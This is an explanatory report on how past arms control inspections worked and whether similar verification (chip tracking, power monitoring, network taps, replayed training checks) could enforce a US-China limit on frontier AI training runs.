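| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles | Throughout the destruction |
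| Close-out | Confirm that a site had stopped all banned work | As each site closed |
| Short-notice | Return to current and former sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
| Continuous | Watch what left one missile factory in each country | Day and night for up to 13 years, with up to 30 resident inspectors |

The Votkinsk factory, which the Americans monitored, also made a permitted long-range missile that looked partly like a banned one. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The Americans accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, because a violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide.

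Soviet politics changed along with the inspections. Leaders under Mikhail Gorbachev concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military strength. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that such domestic upheavals can make arms control possible, because rivals who expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

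The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, the two sides never resolved the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. It provided for 12 kinds of inspection and exhibition, as well as continuous monitoring of missile factories. To check how many warheads a missile carried, inspectors chose one at a base and the hosts opened its front section. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. New START, signed in 2010, reduced inspections to two kinds and 18 a year. The two countries had carried out 328 of these inspections by the time they were halted in 2020.

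### What followed New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. The treaty had allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer.

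Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, as saying that an agreement with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* says that Beijing therefore insists that the other two make large cuts first.

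The United States and Russia agreed the day after the treaty expired that they needed to start talks quickly. The talks had still not begun by late September (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

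The United States and Russia had practised methods of counting warheads for decades, so saving New START did not require new ones. They stopped using these methods when their relations collapsed over Ukraine and the American government lost interest in a treaty without China.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

SALT and START limited the arsenals of countries that already had nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that other countries do not start making them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members other than the five recognised nuclear powers must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

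Safeguards work much like a financial audit. The operator of a plant records all the uranium and plutonium that it receives, ships and holds. Inspectors examine the records, weigh and sample some of the material, seal containers and install cameras. For each accounting period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The result should be zero, but it rarely is, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. The inspectors have to decide whether the gap is large enough to suggest that someone has taken material.

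The IAEA uses a measure called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture. Critics consider them too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

Inspectors also have to find a diversion before the country can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA calls this timely detection. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which need little further processing. It allows three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

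This system works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Enough material for several bombs could go missing without showing up in the annual accounts. Inspectors at such plants have to draw up accounts more often and rely heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that track the material as it moves.

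Inspections failed more seriously in Iraq. The IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. The inspectors had checked the declared material competently, but Iraq had not declared the programme.

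The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples of dust that may contain traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a country that is hiding nuclear work can refuse it.

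Vaynman and Volpe explain that many governments let inspectors in because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because it would then have less reason to attack.

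### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members set up no inspections. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not convince everyone without visiting the site.

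Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. The visits ended within a few years, with Russia's military laboratories still closed to visitors.

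In 1995, the Convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001, they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit a random selection, and a member could ask for an investigation of a suspected violation.

The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, fought the random visits. A company can spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars developing a drug, and the organism and growing conditions it uses may be its most valuable secrets. PhRMA also feared that an innocent company would suffer if the public heard that weapons inspectors had visited. It would accept investigations of specific accusations if company secrets were strictly protected.

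In July 2001, the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets and American research on defending against biological attacks without catching a determined cheat. Supporters answered that random visits would make cheating riskier even if they missed some of it. But a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a cheat can clean it in hours, so the administration had a reasonable case that inspectors would often find nothing conclusive.

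The chemical industry had supported inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the drug industry's opposition gave a sceptical government another reason to refuse. AI companies' training methods contain secrets similar to those of drug companies.

### Why inspection can weaken the side that accepts it

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is cheating. Inspectors who visit a military base may confirm that it holds no banned missiles, but they may also learn how to attack it.

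In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. The state under inspection has something to gain from an agreement because it avoids the cost of an arms race, and it loses that reward if the agreement ends. Let R be the largest reward that the other side can afford to offer, G the gain from arming successfully rather than being caught, and k the cost of trying. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability p. With the discount factor d from the earlier worked example, cheating does not pay when

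d × [s + p(1 − s)] × R ≥ d × s × G − k.

The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, either because its new weapons become obvious or because the monitor discovers the effort to build them first. The right side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating.

A state that can cheat faster has to be watched more closely by the other side. Suppose R is 4, G is 8, k is 0.1 and d is 0.9. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, a detection probability of about 8% is enough to deter it. If the chance of success rises to 30% and the other numbers stay the same, the detection probability has to reach about 39%.

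This gives a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If detection above 30% would reveal that much, the two states in the example can make a deal when arming is slow but not when it is fast.

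Without this maximum, they find, an agreement would always be possible, however large the prize for cheating, because the inspected state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. If it then started to arm, the other side would know at once and be no worse off than with no agreement. This qualifies the earlier example, in which a large enough prize required almost certain detection. Inspections may be able to provide that certainty, but a state may be unable to risk revealing everything else inspectors would see.

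Saddam Hussein suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspections that began in 1991. He resisted most at his palaces and at the security service that both hid weapons and protected him. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

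Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and journalists could see a battleship under construction years before anyone could use it. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to verify, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections to keep watch on Germany. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered its shortage of ammunition and equipment, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

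These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and there is also evidence for other explanations. For example, American leaders sometimes avoided limits because they thought they could win an arms race. The theory also does not explain why agreements end. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s because they wanted larger fleets, even though states could still count each other's battleships.

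The trade-off is milder in some cases than in others. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky when civilian companies own the sites and play no part in national security. A neutral inspector can also reduce the risk by reporting only whether a state is complying, if both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. Under the nuclear agreement that Iran signed in 2015, inspectors watched its reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not monitor its military bases in the same way. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran might never have signed without it, because the United States could have used access to the bases to choose targets.

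### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. They assessed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, judging how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses of each and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. The first affects how closely inspectors have to look, and the second affects how much else they will see.

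| | Narrow uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections are necessary, but states can tolerate them | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and satellites: the "dead zone" |

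They found only one arms control agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no way to verify compliance.

Technologies can move between these categories. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses and analysts could tell what most of them were for, so the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to prove it. Armies and businesses had meanwhile come to depend on satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about the satellites.

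Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone, because an outsider would have to look inside a military AI system to tell it from a civilian one, and because many weapons and businesses will use the same technology. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" and suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. They admit that a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

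Their prediction goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which include much of military AI. They were also considering limits on military uses, whereas a limit on how fast anyone trains frontier models would apply to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not need to tell the two apart.

### Does the nuclear analogy hold for AI?

Those who find the comparison useful argue that AI chips may be easier to track than nuclear equipment. According to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide can supply each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A regulator could give every chip an identity, record its owner and check from time to time that the owner still had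 it.

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium, because its danger depends on its use. Eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous wherever they are and whoever holds them, while 10,000 chips may be training a dangerous model or translating text. AI inspectors would therefore count machines that could make something dangerous, rather than counting the dangerous thing itself as nuclear inspectors do.

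The data centers used for the largest training runs are also hard to hide, at least for now. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A satellite could find such a site more easily than Iraq's enrichment laboratories. Belfield concedes that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites or to get the same results with far less compute.

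An inspector in a commercial data centre is less likely than one on an army base to see military secrets, such as a missile or a general's travel plans, which reduces the risk that ruined inspections in Iraq. But a large data centre's customers may include armed forces and intelligence agencies, and its owner has secrets that would be valuable to rivals. Covers on warheads and the sensor at Votkinsk let inspectors answer one question without learning other secrets. Confidential checks on AI chips might do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states could eventually rely on such checks, although many of the tools do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

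The comparison is weakest once training is over. A trained model is a set of files, and copying them leaves the original in place. Inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium by checking what remains, but the same check would not reveal that a model had been copied. A country also cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy. Safeguards could help stop anyone from making a forbidden model, but they offer little help in recovering one.

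AI also has far more civilian value than nuclear energy. Countries could accept strict controls on nuclear material because only a few industries needed it. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s could have solved their verification problem by banning all motor vehicles, since inspectors would not have had to tell an army's trucks from a farmer's. Nobody would have accepted such a ban. A speed limit on frontier training would sacrifice much less, because people could keep using existing models, but the loss would grow with every useful model it delayed.

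The amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon has also stayed much the same for decades, while the compute needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes restricting research on better training methods as well as the size of training runs. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce restrictions on research. Diplomacy is also slow compared with the fall in compute requirements. The IAEA took six years to respond to the discovery in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, and Belfield acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to build.

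Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a rule that deals with part of the dead zone. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. An inspector who found an unregistered cluster would not have to prove what it was for. In 1946, Acheson and Lilienthal likewise wanted the mere existence of an unauthorised nuclear plant to count as a violation. Inspectors would still have to check what the registered chips were doing, and the rule would cover many universities and small companies that have no part in frontier AI.

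Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" have good reason to copy the agency's safeguards. Baker and colleagues divide AI verification into checking the uses of compute that a party declares and making sure that it has no undeclared ones. The IAEA learned the importance of this distinction after failing to detect Iraq's undeclared nuclear program. Supporters have less reason to expect the same politics. The NPT requires inspections of all its members except the five countries that already had nuclear weapons when it was negotiated, which include the United States and China. An agreement to pace frontier AI would have to begin with those two. Belfield proposes selling advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections, which could persuade countries that have to import them but gives the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, no comparable reason to let inspectors in.

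## What could inspectors check about AI development?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to admit inspectors and to forbid any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that limit (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Inspectors would have to work out what training had taken place from chips, electricity, records and people. They could not take the models away to measure them, because a model's weights are what its developer and its government most want to keep from a rival.

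### Four claims to prove

Baker and colleagues recommend keeping accounts of compute. Electricity would be a poor substitute because it has so many other uses, and algorithms would be worse because they take up almost no space. An inspector would need to confirm four things:

1. The country has declared every large group of AI chips and counted the chips correctly.
2. It has declared everything those chips did.
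3. The declared work happened as described. If a company says that it trained a certain model on certain data, it really did.
4. The declared work stays within the limit.

If all four claims are true, nobody in the country can have carried out a large forbidden run. But a cheat needs to get only one false claim past the inspectors, and will choose the one they are worst at checking. If inspectors would discover 95% of false records but only 20% of hidden data centres, the cheat will hide a data centre, and the overall chance of detection is about 20%.

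The fourth claim is easy to check if the rule is a compute threshold, because inspectors only have to add up operations. It would be much harder to check if the rule banned dangerous models, because the two countries would first have to agree on a test for danger.

What inspectors need to check also depends on how the rule is worded. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a threshold can limit either total FLOP or FLOP per second, and that the agreement must list the types of chip it covers. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring above 16 H100 chips, while Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Their methods would miss many smaller projects, but they see this partly as an advantage because governments would have less excuse to watch everybody else's computers.

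### What do chip counts, time and electricity reveal?

Suppose that a declared data centre holds 100,000 chips, and that each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Engineers call this share utilisation. In 90 days the site can supply

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

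where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. It would reach the limit of 10²⁶ in 29 days. An inspector who came twice a year could therefore miss a whole forbidden run, unless cameras, meters or logs covered the time between visits.

Inspectors can rule out a forbidden run without accounting for every hour of every chip. Over a full year, the site supplies about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a forbidden run would take 8% of that. If inspectors can account for more than 92% of the chips' work, too little is left over for a violation. The share they must account for rises as a country adds chips. For a country with a million such chips, the forbidden run is only 0.8% of the total, so inspectors have to account for more than 99%.

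An operator could also lie about utilisation. If it declared 30% while achieving 40%, a quarter of the work would go unreported, enough for a forbidden run in just under four months. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors look for declared jobs that seem to have run more slowly than necessary. This requires knowing how fast a job should have run, which is still a research problem.

Inspectors can separately check the site's electricity use. If each chip, together with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts when busy, the site draws 140 megawatts at full load. If the operator declares that half of the chips were idle but the meter stayed close to 140 megawatts, the declaration is false. But a 5% error in the reading could hide the use of 5,000 chips, which could perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is below the limit, but two such sites working together would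 exceed it.

A power reading does not show what kind of computation the chips are running. Ansari points out that climate simulations can look much like AI training, and that nobody has published figures on how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Software identifies computations more accurately when it also has data on network traffic and how heavily the chips are being used. Such software has recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

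### Sending people to count chips

The simplest method is physical inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. The paper proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and one training run can be split across many small sites.

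Scher and Thiergart's most useful finding for a deal in the near future is that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. For example, if nobody trusts a chip to report its own location, an inspector can check it in person. But Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement. Less keen governments will object to foreign inspectors in their data centres, for the reasons that Coe and Vaynman give.

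Location checks built into chips could eventually replace some of this work. A server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. However, the chip answers using a secret key stored in it, and anyone who extracted that key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

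Uppsala University (2026) proposes combining site visits with constant monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and unusual data would automatically trigger extra visits. No government would have to accuse another to prompt an inspection, a step that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention long avoided.

### Six layers of verification

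Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check all four claims by itself, so the others would be backups.

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data each chip uses, which the chip records in signed logs | Much more secure chips, and software that makes complete logs | A design flaw, or a backdoor that someone adds at the factory |
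| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Taps, and software that compares the traffic with declarations; redesigned hardware for the strongest version | Encryption, or traffic that bypasses the taps |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors, sealed enclosures, and trusted computers to analyse the results | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
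| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Safe ways to report, regular contact with inspectors, perhaps rewards | The cheat uses a few loyal people and watches them closely |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to staff and an agreed list of topics | People lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and secret sources | Little that major powers lack | Counter-intelligence, or evidence that a state cannot show to others |

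The chip's own security features give inspectors the clearest view of what the chip is doing, because with any other method they have to infer it from outside. But these features have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of them. Designers cannot repair most hardware flaws once a chip has left the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

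Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because technicians can add them to existing chips, and engineers can design them for security alone. But accurate accounts might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Inspectors could start soonest with the methods that rely on people. OpenAI listed 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A government hiding a project of this size would have to keep that many people quiet, as well as the technicians who ran the data centre. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

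The cheapest way to check whether a company is complying with a slowdown is to rely on what its staff know. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know what the company is training, so the same automation that makes a slowdown seem urgent also weakens this check. Managers, builders and maintenance staff would still know something, though perhaps not enough to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

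Several mediocre layers can add up to a good system. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of revealing a violation, four layers would have a 94% chance of revealing it. That is the probability needed in the earlier worked example when the prize for cheating was worth 300. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a government that controls both the building and its staff can attack several layers at once. But each attack involves more people, any of whom might talk.

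### What can chips report about themselves?

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. The ones that depend on the chips themselves are at very different stages:

| Stage | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Exists, but for other purposes | Counters in Nvidia's H100 that record operations, memory use and power; security features that check the chip's software when it starts |
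| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks through software; remote confirmation of a chip's state, using security features already on sale |
| Needs research and has no working prototype | Meters that resist tampering and add up all the FLOP a chip performs; a separate processor that watches the chip; off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments sign; chips with built-in limits on how many can work together |

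The existing counters may be unreliable as a meter, because Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner who can alter the chip's basic software may be able to alter the readings. One proposal for a meter that is harder to tamper with would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each circuit would hold an allowance that ran down as the chip worked. When it ran out, the chip would stop until an authority renewed the allowance.

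Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are generally the least mature, although physical inspection is an exception.

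Companies that regulate themselves have even fewer options. They can keep billing records, use the security features they already have and refuse service to suspicious customers, but Ansari considers new hardware practically unachievable unless the law requires it. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but its controls concern models rather than chips.

Ansari recommends devices that show evidence of tampering, which inspectors could look for in a random sample. The chips would not have to be tamper-proof, because a government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and change its circuits but could hardly do this to thousands one by one. A backdoor added at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run. These judgments are Ansari's own reading of published research, and secret work by chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further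 along.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can check that declared training really happened by repeating some of it. Each step of training slightly changes a model's weights. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, records the data used in between, and immediately gives the inspectors a hash of each copy, which is a short code calculated from the file. The hash commits the developer to that copy without revealing it, because any change to the file changes the hash and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

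Later, the inspectors choose a few intervals at random. A computer they trust loads the saved weights, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer made up the record, the result should not match that copy.

Inspectors can have a high chance of detecting false records by checking a small sample. If a share f of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among k checks is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would catch an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records with 96% probability, however many records there were. For the site with 100,000 chips, a forbidden run would take up 8% of a year's work. If 8% of the records were falsified to hide it, about 40 checks would give the same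 96% probability.

These figures assume that a check always recognises a false record, which is less certain. Because computers round off numbers, chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes its own method of auditing training, describes exact repetition as difficult in systems tuned for speed. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) accepts any result within a set tolerance, but a wider tolerance makes cheating easier. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might construct fake records that survive a partial repetition. To catch those, inspectors would need further tests that researchers have not finished developing.

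A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything else about it, so inspectors would not have to repeat the calculation. According to *OVIG*, such proofs still require too much computation for the routine training of large models.

### How could a company keep its secrets?

To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the developer's weights, data and code, which the developer would not willingly send to a foreign government. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors supply the machines and make sure nobody tampers with them. The inspected country controls outside communications, supervises the work, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. The cluster can take in large amounts of information but releases only a short answer, such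 as "pass" or "fail".

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a design in which secret data never leave the inspected data centre. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published the design as a working draft to invite criticism. It has five steps:

1. Network taps copy all the data that enter or leave a group of AI servers, calculate hashes, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else went out.
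2. The operator stores the original data, or keeps the means to reproduce them.
3. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers on its own premises.
4. Each side has its own computer there. Both confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the work and check it against the rules.
5. If the two computers agree, a short answer goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

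The only parts that both sides have to trust are plain optical components, such as strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The two sides never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya writes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

An operator might still smuggle results past the taps by hiding a message in the timing of data packets, or in parts of a packet that normally contain arbitrary numbers. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that removes the timing signals and replaces those numbers with random ones that both sides help to choose. The gateway makes it hard to get a model produced by forbidden work out of the building, but it does not stop chips from doing that work. Guards and cameras would have to catch hidden cables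 and smuggled disks.

The inspectors' equipment could leak secrets too. A machine rigged to fail checks could reveal one bit of information with each failure, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that does not require inspectors to see code. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. Text takes up little space, so the group could still answer users' questions. But it could not take part efficiently in a large training run, whose chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights. Inspectors would check the cables and the speed of the outside connection. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology.

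### Could inspectors check a speed limit?

A limit on training compute would not directly limit the speed of automated AI research, which is the aim of Amodei's speed limit. Agents that write code and analyse experiments are using trained models. This is called inference, and it does not count towards a training threshold.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, an engineering company that builds verification hardware, suggests proving, for example, that certain chips only run models and never train them, or that the model a company uses for its own research has passed agreed tests. Such proof would be useful to a rival but wouldn't show how fast the research was going.

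The two countries could instead cap the number of chips that each company may use for research agents. Inspectors would then have to distinguish agents improving the company's next model from agents writing software for customers. These agents may look the same to anyone who cannot read their instructions.

Cankaya expects that knowing the total FLOP of a training run, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop secret development, and so wants to capture evidence of every computing job. This might let inspectors check a speed limit, but it would also put far more of a company's secrets within reach of the inspection system. Ansari found almost no published work on hardware for governing inference.

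### Costs, timetables and trials

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concluded that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require purpose-built hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart were also hopeful, but wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used.

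Cankaya wants a system that countries could install within weeks or months, so the design uses parts that are already for sale. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya points out that suppliers sell optical splitters in large numbers and that stock exchanges use programmable taps that can handle 800 gigabits per second. It is less clear whether splitters would work on the connections between AI chips during training.

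Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's target for a whole verification system is less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 a chip, that is less than $300 million for the site with 100,000 chips, and ideally less than $30 million. Nobody has tested this target by building a system at that scale.

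Two small trials were under way in 2026, using racks that each hold only dozens of chips. Amodo was building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, had fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job was to try to defeat Lucid's equipment, controlled the test plan and was responsible for publishing the results, including failures. Amodo's description of the two projects gives no results.

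Inspectors may want to wipe a computer's memory and confirm that it is empty, so that no undeclared model or data remains. *Memory Wipes*, early work from Amodo, estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, because writing to its disks is slow. Leaving out the disks would reduce the time to about 43 minutes. A day of downtime is expensive for a commercial data centre, but the disks are an obvious place to hide a model.

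Trials will also have to establish how often honest operators fail a check. Cankaya expects even light sampling to involve millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed because of a software bug or a cosmic ray, inspectors would face several unexplained failures every day. If they treated each one as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they ignored such failures, they could miss real cheating. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would end by identifying a fault or a violation, but does not specify what those investigations would involve.

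## What could be hidden, and how long would a limit hold?

Inspectors at a declared data centre can check only the chips there, so a government that wanted to break a limit on training might keep other chips elsewhere. It might also wait, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, and a smaller project is easier to hide.

### How many chips are missing?

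Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on the AI industry, counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributes about 1.1 million more to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for.

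Most of those million chips were probably not hidden deliberately. A small company's purchase, for example, may have left no public record. But a government that had secretly collected a tenth of them could match the data centre in the earlier example, which had 100,000 chips and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, either. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites.

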